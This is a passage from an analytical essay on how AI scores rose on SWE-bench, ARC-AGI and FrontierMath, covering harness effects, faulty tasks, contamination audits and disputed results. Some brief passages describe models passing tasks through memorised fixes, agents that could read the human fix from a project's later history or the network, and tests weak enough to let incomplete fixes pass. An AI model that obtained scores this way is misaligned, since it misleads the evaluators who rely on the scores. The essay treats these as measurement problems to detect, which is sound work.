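Claude 2 had 61 near misses, and counting them all as successes would raise its score from 4.8% to 7.5%. 84% of its applied patches fixed none of the target tests. The 61 may be an undercount, because the paper elsewhere gives 1,441 applied patches for this condition, while the table adds up to 1,078. The gap is almost exactly the number of patches that the script had to repair, so the table probably leaves those out.

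This measure was also too coarse to show gradual progress. The median task has one target test, which a patch either passes or fails, so there is no partial credit. Counting the regression tests as well would be worse, because a patch that changes nothing passes 51 of the 52 tests in a typical task and would score 98%. A useful partial score would have to reward steps such as finding the right function or reproducing the bug, which the tests don't check.

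Claude 3 Opus solved 3.79% of tasks with retrieved files and 9.39% in the assisted condition, where it received only the relevant code. When Yang and colleagues later ran the same model in SWE-agent, where it had to find the code itself, it solved 10.46%. For this model, the assisted score was a good estimate of what it would achieve with a better harness within months.

GPT-4 solved only 3.40% of tasks when shown the relevant code, but GPT-4 Turbo later solved 12.47% in SWE-agent. Part of the gap may come from the change of model, since the 3.40% belongs to an older version from June 2023. That older version is still the most striking case of hidden ability in the paper, because it solved none of the 574 tasks in a random sample when given retrieved files.

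Claude 3 Opus's assisted score was also too late to help forecast the rise, because the model came out in March 2024, the same month as Devin. In October 2023, a forecaster would have had only Claude 2's improvement from 2% to 6%, which pointed in the right direction but was no basis for predicting 20% or 43% the next summer.

The researchers generated only one patch per task to save money, so the first experiments didn't test repeated attempts. But different models solved different tasks. Given the right files, Claude 2 solved 110 tasks and SWE-Llama 13b solved 91, but Claude 2 solved only 42% of the tasks that SWE-Llama did. Together they solved about 163, or 7.1% of the benchmark. This suggests that each model had some chance of solving many of the tasks, rather than that a fixed set was easy and the rest were out of reach. The large gain that Brown and colleagues later got from repeated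 attempts on SWE-bench Lite supports the same interpretation.

Jimenez and colleagues' diagnosis of the failures was probably the best guide to what needed to change, though it didn't predict how far scores would rise. Claude 2's score fell from 1.96% with 13,000 tokens of retrieved code to 1.22% with 50,000, even though the larger selection contained 51% of the files that needed editing on average, up from 30%. The model had trouble picking out the relevant code from the rest. The researchers also noted that many near misses broke some other part of the project that the model couldn't see, and suggested letting models run their fixes against existing tests before submitting, which is more or less what Devin and SWE-agent did.

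### What the harness added

Devin, an AI agent for software development made by Cognition, solved 79 of 570 randomly chosen tasks (13.86%), according to the company's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024). With a sample of that size, the true rate could be from about 11% to 17%, so Devin and SWE-agent, which scored 12.47%, are effectively tied. Devin had a copy of the project, could run code, and had up to 45 minutes per task. It needed more than ten minutes for 72% of the tasks it solved, which suggests that trying things out and fixing mistakes helped.

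Cognition also did its own assisted run, in which Devin could see the final tests and solved 23 of 100 tasks. Some of this gain came from better information for debugging, but at least one newly solvable task had a test that required the exact wording of an error message, which Devin could not have produced through skill alone. Assisted runs can therefore reveal faulty tasks as well as hidden ability.

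We can't tell from Devin's score how much of the rise came from the harness, because Cognition doesn't name the models inside it. SWE-agent's results allow that comparison. Yang and colleagues give a single version for their GPT-4 results, the GPT-4 Turbo preview from November 2023, so the scores of 1.31% and 12.47% come from the same model. Jimenez and colleagues write that GPT-4 rose from 1.3% to 3.4% when shown the relevant code, but the first number appears to be GPT-4 Turbo's and the second belongs to the older GPT-4.

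Yang and colleagues also tested an intermediate setup on Lite, in which GPT-4 Turbo could use an ordinary Linux command line but none of SWE-agent's special tools.

| How GPT-4 Turbo ran | Solved on Lite | Average cost per solved task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieved files, one patch | 2.67% | $0.13 |
| Command line | 7.33% | $0.79 |
| Command line, with a worked example | 11.00% | $1.46 |
| SWE-agent | 18.00% | $1.67 |

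More than half of the total gain came from letting the model explore the repository, run code and see a worked example, before the special tools were added. The runs also cost about 13 times as much by the end, so some of the apparent harness effect comes from test-time compute.

The design of the tools also affected the score. Removing the editing command cut it from 18.0% to 10.3%, and allowing edits with syntax errors cut it to 15.0%. With a search tool that showed results one at a time, the score was 12.0%, lower than the 15.7% with no search tool, because the model tended to page through every result until it ran out of money or space in its context window. The smaller differences could be chance, since three points on Lite is only nine tasks.

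The harness changed which model scored higher. With retrieved files, Claude 3 Opus solved almost three times as many tasks as GPT-4 Turbo. In SWE-agent, Claude 3 Opus solved fewer, but Yang and colleagues had designed the tools around GPT-4 Turbo, which may have given that model an advantage.

By August 2024, GPT-4 had reached 28.3% on Lite with a harness called CodeR, according to OpenAI, while the best system with any model had reached 43%. Scores on Lite had started at 2.67%, so nearly two thirds of the rise was possible without a model newer than GPT-4. This split is rough because "GPT-4" covers several versions and a better model may get more out of the same harness.

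### Better models in simpler harnesses

After that, scores kept rising even as harnesses became simpler. Anthropic ran the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a short prompt and two tools, one for typing commands and one for viewing and editing files. It solved 49% of Verified, ahead of a previous best of 45%. By July 2025, the SWE-bench team had a 100-line Python harness that reached 65%. This suggests that better models, rather than clever harnesses, were driving the scores, and that the models had learned to do for themselves much of what SWE-agent's tools had done for GPT-4 Turbo.

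Models also became better at recovering from their own mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo's successful runs in SWE-agent took a median of 12 steps, while its failures averaged 21. Yang and colleagues concluded that a bigger budget probably wouldn't help much. That was reasonable for GPT-4 Turbo, whose chance of eventually making a successful edit fell from 90.5% to 57.2% after one failed edit. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, many successful runs took hundreds of turns. Anthropic's engineers saw it correct itself more often than older models and try different solutions where those models had repeated the same error. On long tasks, better recovery alone can raise the pass rate substantially.

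Harnesses still made a difference for particular models. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 23% in SWE-agent and 33.2% in Agentless. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom harness. The largest gap was for DeepSeek's R1-0528, which scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools and 57.6% in DeepSeek's own test with Agentless. Brand and Denain suggest that developers tune their models for some harnesses more than others, and saw some models fail simply because they couldn't call the tools.

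Most of the tasks are small. OpenAI's reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the code would need under 15 minutes for 39% of the Verified tasks, between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%, and more than four hours for only three tasks. These estimates may be too low. When the research organisation METR had engineers do four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Nearly half of the Verified tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. A high score is good evidence that a model can fix small, well-described bugs in well-known Python projects, but weaker evidence that it can do other software work.

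### Scores above the apparent ceiling

By February 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were to blame, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

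In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that weren't in the description. For example, one task from the code checker pylint is to show type hints in diagrams, but its tests import a function called "get_annotation", so a working patch fails if its function has any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that wasn't in the description. One task from sympy, an algebra library, describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

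The year before, Brand and Denain had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty. They looked at 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved, judged 14 of them invalid, and extrapolated. The 82 tasks that OpenAI judged faulty make up 16% of the benchmark, even without counting any faults among the 362 tasks it didn't audit. Brand and Denain's estimate was lower even though they had judged strictly to get an upper limit, which shows how hard it is to agree on what counts as faulty.

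If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. Two months after the audit, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, and Claude Opus 5 reached 96.0% in July. Opus 5 therefore solved about 480 tasks. Only 418 are free of the faults OpenAI found, so it must have passed at least 62 of the 82 faulty ones.

This could happen in a few ways. Some of the faulty tasks may have been difficult rather than impossible, since the audit could include tasks that o3 solved in some of its 64 runs. A strong model might also use the project's conventions to guess what the hidden tests require, or it might remember the original fix.

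### Memorised fixes

OpenAI gives a clear example of the last possibility, a Django task whose tests require a new option called "edit_only" that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that an option of that name had appeared around Django 4.1, and the model solved the task. It was one of 31 tasks GPT-5.2 solved that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

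OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three other models about each Verified task for up to 15 turns, to test what they had memorized. All three reproduced parts of some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the new line of code and its position in the file from just a task's ID number. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't revealed too much. The results are strong evidence that the models had been trained on some of the tasks, but they don't show how much this raised scores, because OpenAI doesn't report how often it found strong contamination or what the scores would be without it.

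Contamination is an unlikely explanation for the early rise. Jimenez and colleagues found that Claude 2, when given the right files, had similar scores on tasks from before 2023 (4.87%) and on newer ones (4.23%). Yang and colleagues found no link between an issue's age and SWE-agent's success. Nobody can repeat this check on current models, because the benchmark dates from October 2023 and all of its tasks predate the models' training cutoffs.

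For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic instead had a Claude model estimate, from 0 to 1, how likely it was that each patch came from memory. The auditing model looked for copied code and distinctive comments, and discounted similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then dropped every task flagged for any of the compared models and recalculated the scores, repeating this at a range of cut-offs. At a cut-off of 0.7, which removed 8% to 15% of the tasks, Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The lead remained substantial at every cut-off, according to *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of Anthropic's analysis.

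That is a good answer to the claim that memory explains the difference between the two models, but a weaker one to the claim that memory inflates both models' scores. An auditor looking for copied text would probably miss a case like "edit_only", where the model remembered one fact and wrote the rest itself.

Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, the Verified score rose from 80.8% to 93.9%, and the score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, rose from 53.4% to 77.8%. On the logit scale, where equal steps mean equal changes in ability, those are gains of 1.3 and 1.1. OpenAI's questioning had found much less contamination in Pro, and no model could recite a complete fix from it. If memory explained most of the improvement on Verified, the gain on Pro should have been much smaller.

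Agents can also look up the answer during the test. A copy of a project often includes its later history, which contains the human fix. Epoch AI therefore deletes all history after the issue and cuts off network access, and Cognition also removed the later history for Devin. A score is harder to trust if the harness lets the agent access either the later history or the network.

### SWE-bench Pro

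Scale AI, a data company, made SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks require larger changes across several files. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 as a replacement for Verified. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Scores started well above zero but rose much faster than on Verified, where going from 33.2% to 80.9% took about a year and a half. The 80.3% matches the score that R&D World lists for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. *How good is Mythos?* puts the earlier Mythos Preview roughly three months ahead of the trend on Pro, with a warning that memorisation may have helped.

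OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro. An automatic filter marked 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. In a separate review of the same 286 tasks, with five engineers per task, the engineers found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

As with Verified, the best score on Pro is higher than it could be if every broken task were impossible. With 30% of the tasks broken, about 512 are sound, but a model scoring 80.3% has solved 587. Some of the faults make tasks easier. The fault the engineers chose most often, for 9.4% of the whole benchmark, was "low-coverage tests", which let an incomplete fix pass. Because some faults can inflate the score, simply adjusting it upward wouldn't correct for them all.

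OpenAI doesn't say which harnesses produced the 23.3% and the 80.3%, so a change of harness could account for part of the difference. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT models consistently did better in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than in a plain command-line one. GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% in Codex and 50.5% in the plain harness, and for GPT-5 the gap was 25 points. GPT-5.4 nano scored 37.4% in the plain harness and 52.1% in Codex, almost level with the full model. But Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in the plain harness, slightly more than the 53.4% that Anthropic had reported.

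In November 2026 the software company Morph listed results collected from developers, the highest of which was 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. The highest score in Scale AI's own runs, which use the same harness for every model, was 61.5% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Because these scores are for different models, the 28-point gap can't be attributed to the harness alone.

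## ARC-AGI: grid puzzles and games, three rises in two years

ARC-AGI has three versions, and on each of them the best language models have gone from 5% or less to more than 95%. The first gains on its puzzles came from having a model write thousands of candidate solutions, whereas SWE-bench scores first rose because developers gave models better tools. The next gains on the puzzles came from models that reason at length before they answer.

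### The puzzle format

François Chollet published the first version in 2019 to test whether a program can solve problems it couldn't have prepared for. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, usually about three, in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Real grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, which can be written as the digits 0 to 9. Here is a made-up puzzle that is much smaller than most:

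```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
3 0 0     0 0 0      0 4 0     0 0 0      6 0 0     ? ? ?
0 0 0  →  0 0 0      0 0 2  →  0 0 0      0 0 7  →  ? ? ?
0 0 5     3 0 5      0 0 0     0 4 2      0 0 0     ? ? ?
```

The coloured cells fall to the bottom, so the answer has 6 0 7 in its last row and zeros everywhere else. Solvers get two attempts at each test grid (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2024*, 2024), and every cell has to be right. An answer ending in 6 0 6 earns nothing, even though eight of its nine cells are correct.

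Giving credit for each correct cell would be far too generous. In this example, copying the test grid unchanged gets five of the nine cells right. In a 30-by-30 puzzle where the rule changes only 20 cells, it would get 97.8% of the cells right. SWE-bench's regression tests pose the same problem, since an empty patch passes most of them.

ARC-AGI-1 has 1,000 puzzles. The 800 public ones include 400 easy puzzles for practice and 400 harder ones for evaluation. ARC Prize keeps 100 semi-private, for testing commercial models over the internet, and 100 fully private, for contests. Scores on the public puzzles are less trustworthy because models may have trained on them. The sets also differ in difficulty. Two people who tried the private set scored 97% and 98%.

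### ARC-AGI-1: from 5% to 87.5%

The table includes two systems by independent developers, Ryan Greenblatt and Jeremy Berman, who had a language model write many programs for each puzzle and kept the ones that worked on the examples.

| System | Semi-private puzzles | Public evaluation puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, answering directly | 5% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answering directly | 14% | 21% |
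| o1-preview, September 2024 | 18% | 21% |
| Greenblatt's search with GPT-4o | 43% | 42% |
| Berman's search with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.6% | 58.5% |
| o3 preview, December 2024, less compute | 75.7% | |
| o3 preview, December 2024, more compute | 87.5% | |
| Released o3, April 2025, low effort | 41% | |
| Released o3, April 2025, medium effort | 53% | |

In the first ARC-AGI contest, in 2020, no entry based on deep learning (the neural-network method behind language models) scored above 1%. But an entry that didn't use deep learning solved 20% of the private puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written grid operations. Together, that year's entries solved 49%, so about half the test could be solved by brute force years before GPT-4o scored 5%.

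OpenAI's first reasoning models raised scores modestly. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o1-preview did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the public puzzles and took over ten times as long. The best score for the o1 models was 32%, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*. The o3 preview scored 87.5% in the same month that OpenAI released the full version of o1.

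### Two models called o3

The o3 released to customers in April 2025 was a different model from the preview and scored far lower. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the differences. The released model could also read images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. More importantly, it had less computing power, and OpenAI hadn't trained it directly on ARC puzzles. The preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, presumably meaning public puzzles, since the rest were unavailable.

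Training on the public puzzles is legitimate, since ARC Prize publishes them so that solvers can learn the format. But the preview had trained on them, which makes its score a poor comparison with that of a model that hadn't.

The o3 preview used far more compute than the released model. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ARC-AGI-2* that the preview cost $200 per puzzle in the cheaper run and $20,000 in the expensive one. These figures are rough; Greenblatt, writing when the results came out, put the cheaper run at $20. The released o3 at medium effort cost $2.52 per puzzle on the harder ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. Using 172 times as much compute raised the preview's score from 75.7% to 87.5%, a gain of only about 1.6 points per doubling.

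OpenAI never released the preview, so outsiders can't separate the effect of training on the puzzles from the effect of compute. The released model sets a lower limit on the part of the preview's score that depended on neither. It scored 53%, ten times GPT-4o's score, without direct training on the puzzles, although ARC Prize thinks some indirect exposure is likely. The 53% is slightly too low, because the model returned no answer on seven of the 100 puzzles and ARC Prize counted those as wrong.

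The preview's score was also a good guide to what cheaper models would soon do. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% on ARC-AGI-1 for 49 cents per puzzle, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). The preview's cheaper run had scored about the same eleven months earlier, at an estimated price about 400 times as high.

### What thousands of programs revealed

Six months before the o3 preview, there was already strong evidence that GPT-4o's 5% was misleading. In June 2024, Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, reported solving half of a random sample of 100 public evaluation puzzles with the same model. The method worked like this:

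1. GPT-4o received each puzzle as images and as text, along with handwritten examples of careful reasoning, and wrote about 5,000 Python programs that might carry out the rule.
2. Greenblatt's software ran the programs on the example pairs and chose the 12 most promising. GPT-4o saw what these had actually produced and wrote about 3,000 corrected versions.
3. The programs that reproduced every example voted on the answer, and the three most popular answers went in as submissions.

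This is possible because the software can use the example pairs to reject wrong programs without seeing the answer to the test grid. Submitting three answers instead of the usual two made little difference to the score, which was 48% with two.

With the best prompt and no corrections, 1,024 programs per puzzle solved 30% of the puzzles, and each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points. Corrections raised the score from 37% to 50%, a much larger gain than Greenblatt had expected. Reaching 50% without them would have taken around 100,000 programs per puzzle with the best prompt, or 1.5 million with the first prompt.

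This ability may have come partly from the search that Greenblatt had built around GPT-4o. Commenters on his post argued that a human had studied the test and devised a strategy for it, and that GPT-4o had done only part of the work. They had a point, since Greenblatt spent six days and about $40,000 on the project, much of the time on writing prompts and finding better ways to show the grids as text. Brute-force search without any language model had also reached 40% on the private puzzles, so a score in the forties doesn't by itself require much intelligence from the model.

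Greenblatt replies that searching a few thousand programs only works if the model's guesses are already close, because thousands of random Python programs wouldn't solve any puzzles. I find this limited point convincing, and the corrections support it, because GPT-4o had to understand what was wrong with a program to fix it.

GPT-4o also had weaknesses that had little to do with reasoning. For example, it couldn't reliably read the colours in images of grids larger than 12 by 12.

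Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation. GPT-4o had probably seen the public puzzles, which are on GitHub, but a smaller run of the same method scored 43% on the semi-private puzzles and 42% on the public ones. This suggests that GPT-4o could write a correct program for many puzzles, but so rarely that finding it took a search and a reliable check.

Contest entrants got a similar result by retraining their models. The ARChitects, who won the 2024 prize, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on each puzzle's own examples just before it answered. The model solved 53.5% of the private puzzles.

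From these results, Chollet and colleagues estimated in their 2024 report that a method like Greenblatt's could reach 85% with about 100 million programs per puzzle, which would cost millions of dollars for 100 puzzles. ARC Prize had written that September that such a search was impractical. The o3 preview scored 87.5% with a different method. By the later estimate of $20,000 per puzzle, it cost about $2 million for 100 puzzles, roughly in line with the report's estimate.

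### Near misses

Berman's search also used partial credit (Berman, 2024, *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*). Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a first batch of programs, and the software ranked them by how many example grids they got completely right, breaking ties by the number of correct cells. The best programs went back to the model as starting points for the next batch, for up to 500 programs per puzzle.

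Berman tested whether the extra rounds helped by generating 200 programs for each of 60 practice puzzles, either in a single batch or in four successive batches of 50. The single batch solved 42 puzzles and the four batches solved 45, a difference that could be chance. But on several puzzles that only the four-batch version solved, the single batch had produced many programs that were wrong by only one or two cells.

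This is the closest thing to near-miss data from before o3, and it fits the idea that exact-match marking was hiding progress. The evidence is thin, though, because Berman gives only three examples, all from the easy practice set, and doesn't compare model generations. Cell counts helped the search choose between programs for the same puzzle, but nobody had shown that they could predict a later model's score.

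### ARC-AGI-2: from 3% to over 90%

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It uses the same format as the first version, but its puzzles combine several rules or apply one rule many times in a row. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a frame, resize the coloured shapes and fit each into a hole of the same shape. Each puzzle in the evaluation sets was solved by at least two members of the public.

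In May 2025, the best models scored 3.0% on the 120 semi-private puzzles, or about four puzzles. Chollet and colleagues warned that scores below 5% were generally not meaningful. The same models scored between 21% and 53% on ARC-AGI-1, so only the older test still showed meaningful differences between them.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | o3, medium effort | 3.0% |
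| November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | 24% (private set) |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.2% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 83.3% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.0% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |

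The scores from December to April are the developers' own, as listed by There's An AI For That, and the last two come from ARC Prize. The best score rose fastest between 24 November 2025 and 5 March 2026, gaining 46 points. On the logit scale, it rose by about 0.6 a month in that period, only a little faster than the 0.5 a month from May to November. Much of the apparent acceleration came from scores passing through the middle of the range.

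Models with harnesses again reached higher scores slightly before models alone did. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% with software that made it check and revise its answers, which increased the cost per puzzle from 81 cents to $31. GPT-5.2 Pro reached about the same score in December, and Gemini 3.1 Pro easily passed it in February. These results came after scores had already risen from near zero, so nobody could have used them in May to predict the rise.

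Some of the rise probably reflects training on similar puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or any colours. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the launch paper for the benchmark's third version, takes this as evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model's training, and suggests that developers had trained their models on large numbers of ARC-like puzzles, intentionally or not. The colour names show that the model knew the format, but not how much this raised its score.

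### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The third version replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no explanation of the controls or the goal. Each game has several levels that build on one another, with 183 levels across the 25 public games, according to *Schema* (2026). Of the remaining games, 55 are semi-private and 55 are private. ARC Prize made the public games easier on purpose, so scores on them aren't comparable with semi-private scores.

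The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people need. For each level, ARC Prize takes a roughly median count, *h*, from the people who finished it on their first try. If the model finishes in *a* actions, its score for the level is

S = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)².

A model that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level. One that takes ten times as many would get 1%, but ARC Prize stops models at five times the human count to save money. Each level's weight equals its number, so later levels count for more. A game's score is the weighted average over all its levels, with unfinished levels counted as zero, and it can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished.

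This gives partial credit, but weak performances all score close to zero. In a seven-level game, the weights add up to 28, so finishing only the first level at human speed earns 1/28, or 3.6%. A benchmark score of 0.5% could come from a model that does this in one of every seven games, or from a model that has learned something about every game and clears the first level of each, but needs nearly three times as many actions as people.

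| Date | Model | Semi-private score, standard harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

OpenAI's models went from 0.43% to 7.8% to 62.7% in about four months. The first increase was arguably as large as the second, though much smaller in percentage points, because both were about 3.0 on the logit scale. That scale is designed for pass rates, so it fits this score only loosely.

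### Two settings that tripled a score

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes OpenAI's July 2026 investigation into why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had finished a Pokémon game, did so badly on these simple games. ARC Prize's standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

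OpenAI changed the setup to keep the model's reasoning from one turn to the next and to summarise old material instead of deleting it, a method called compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

Both settings used the same model, and neither included advice about the games. But OpenAI ran the test itself and doesn't give a separate score for each setting. News coverage compared the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, although GPT-5.6 Sol played the public games and Opus 5 played the semi-private ones. With the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so its 38.3% would probably have been much lower on the games Opus 5 played. OpenAI's estimate that the average human tester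 scored 48% on the public games is a better comparison.

Chollet accepted general-purpose settings as fair if every customer can use them and testers report both the settings and the cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Harnesses that contain knowledge of the test were still not allowed.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize ran it both ways on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports these scores:

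| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, with compaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored twice as high with no private reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. When its private reasoning was also preserved, GPT-6 Astra scored nearly 100% at every setting and cost less to run. At maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human count on 96% of levels.

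### Whether anything gave warning

Models that scored well on the older puzzles still scored poorly on the games in ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% on ARC-AGI-2 and 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3. Even in November 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

Finishing a level didn't reliably show that a model understood the game, either. The first level of each game is a tutorial, and random play wins the first level of one public game about once in 355 tries. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May 2026, describes a game in which Claude Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions while misunderstanding what a click did. The model kept the same mistaken idea in the second level and never recovered.

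ARC Prize found that once a leading model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to solve games slowly at first and to lag behind people in efficiency. If the finding is right, there was never much of an intermediate stage for the efficiency score to measure.

The launch paper contained a clearer warning. With a harness from a team at Duke University that let the model run code to search its own history, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game. On another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that harnesses built around particular games don't carry over to new ones, which was a fair reason to keep them off the official leaderboard. But with the harness, a model that scored 0.50% overall could play at least one of the games almost perfectly.

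In May, ARC Prize analyzed 160 replays and found that models often identified what an action did but failed to turn it into a theory of the game. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory. GPT-5.5 often produced the right theory but kept dropping it, and it explained one game as Tetris, then Frogger, then Pong. ARC Prize described GPT-5.5's problem as a failure to compress its observations into a plan.

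Given the results of OpenAI's experiment, GPT-5.5 seems to have kept starting over at least partly because it lost its reasoning after every move. Running it with its reasoning preserved would have shown how much of the later score it could already have achieved in the spring, but OpenAI published that comparison only for GPT-5.6 Sol.

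## FrontierMath: research-level problems and a faulty answer key

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 preview had solved 25.2% of the problems in FrontierMath, where no earlier model had passed 2%. The version of o3 later released to customers scored much lower, as it did on ARC-AGI-1. In its June 2026 correction, Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems, which suggests that some correct answers had been marked wrong from the start.

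### One exact answer per problem

More than 60 mathematicians wrote the original problems. A model answers by submitting a short Python function that returns a value, often a whole number. In Epoch AI's current harness, the model can use up to a million tokens to reason and run Python code. Once it has used 660,000 tokens, it has to submit an answer in its next message.

In *Calabi-Yau at 50*, the mathematician Yang-Hui He (2026) describes writing problems for the hardest tier, where each answer had to be an exact number of about 20 digits or more. In a public example by the number theorist Ken Ono, the solver must find a prime that meets four conditions, use it to take the limit of an expression built from an infinite sum and an infinite product, and turn the result into an integer of about 70 digits. A model that has the right ideas but makes one calculation error gets no credit.

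With answers like these, a computer can mark hundreds of problems. First Proof, a test that asks for proofs, has only ten problems per batch because people have to check the proofs. On FrontierMath, though, a model gets full marks for the right number regardless of how it found the answer. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said that most of the Tier 3 solutions the team had seen, and many of the Tier 2 ones, came from "heuristic shortcuts rather than genuine mathematical understanding" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back*).

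FrontierMath groups its problems into four tiers of difficulty. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. The first version had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4. Epoch published twelve of these as samples and tests models on the other 338.

### Tiers 1 to 3: from under 2% to 50%

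| Date | Model | Tester | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | Best model at launch | Epoch AI | under 2% |
| December 2024 | o3 preview | OpenAI | 25.2% |
| January 2025 | o3-mini, high effort, with Python | OpenAI | over 32% |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini, high effort | Epoch AI | 11% |
| April 2025 | Released o3 | Epoch AI | about 10% |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5, medium effort | Epoch AI | 25%, or 29% with ten times the token limit |
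| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Epoch AI | 38% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Epoch AI | 50% |

The o3 preview's score comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, and OpenAI's score for o3-mini comes from OpenAI (2025). The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

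Epoch's own results rise much more gradually than OpenAI's, from under 2% to about 10% in five months, and don't reach 25% until GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is still fast. He recalls a feeling at the benchmark's launch that models wouldn't pass 5% for years.

### Why o3 has two scores

OpenAI's December chart showed two scores for o3, the higher one from a run with more compute. The lower score matched the one Epoch measured in April, according to BusinessGhana. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had said the 25% came from aggressive test-time compute settings, Dataconomy (2025) reported.

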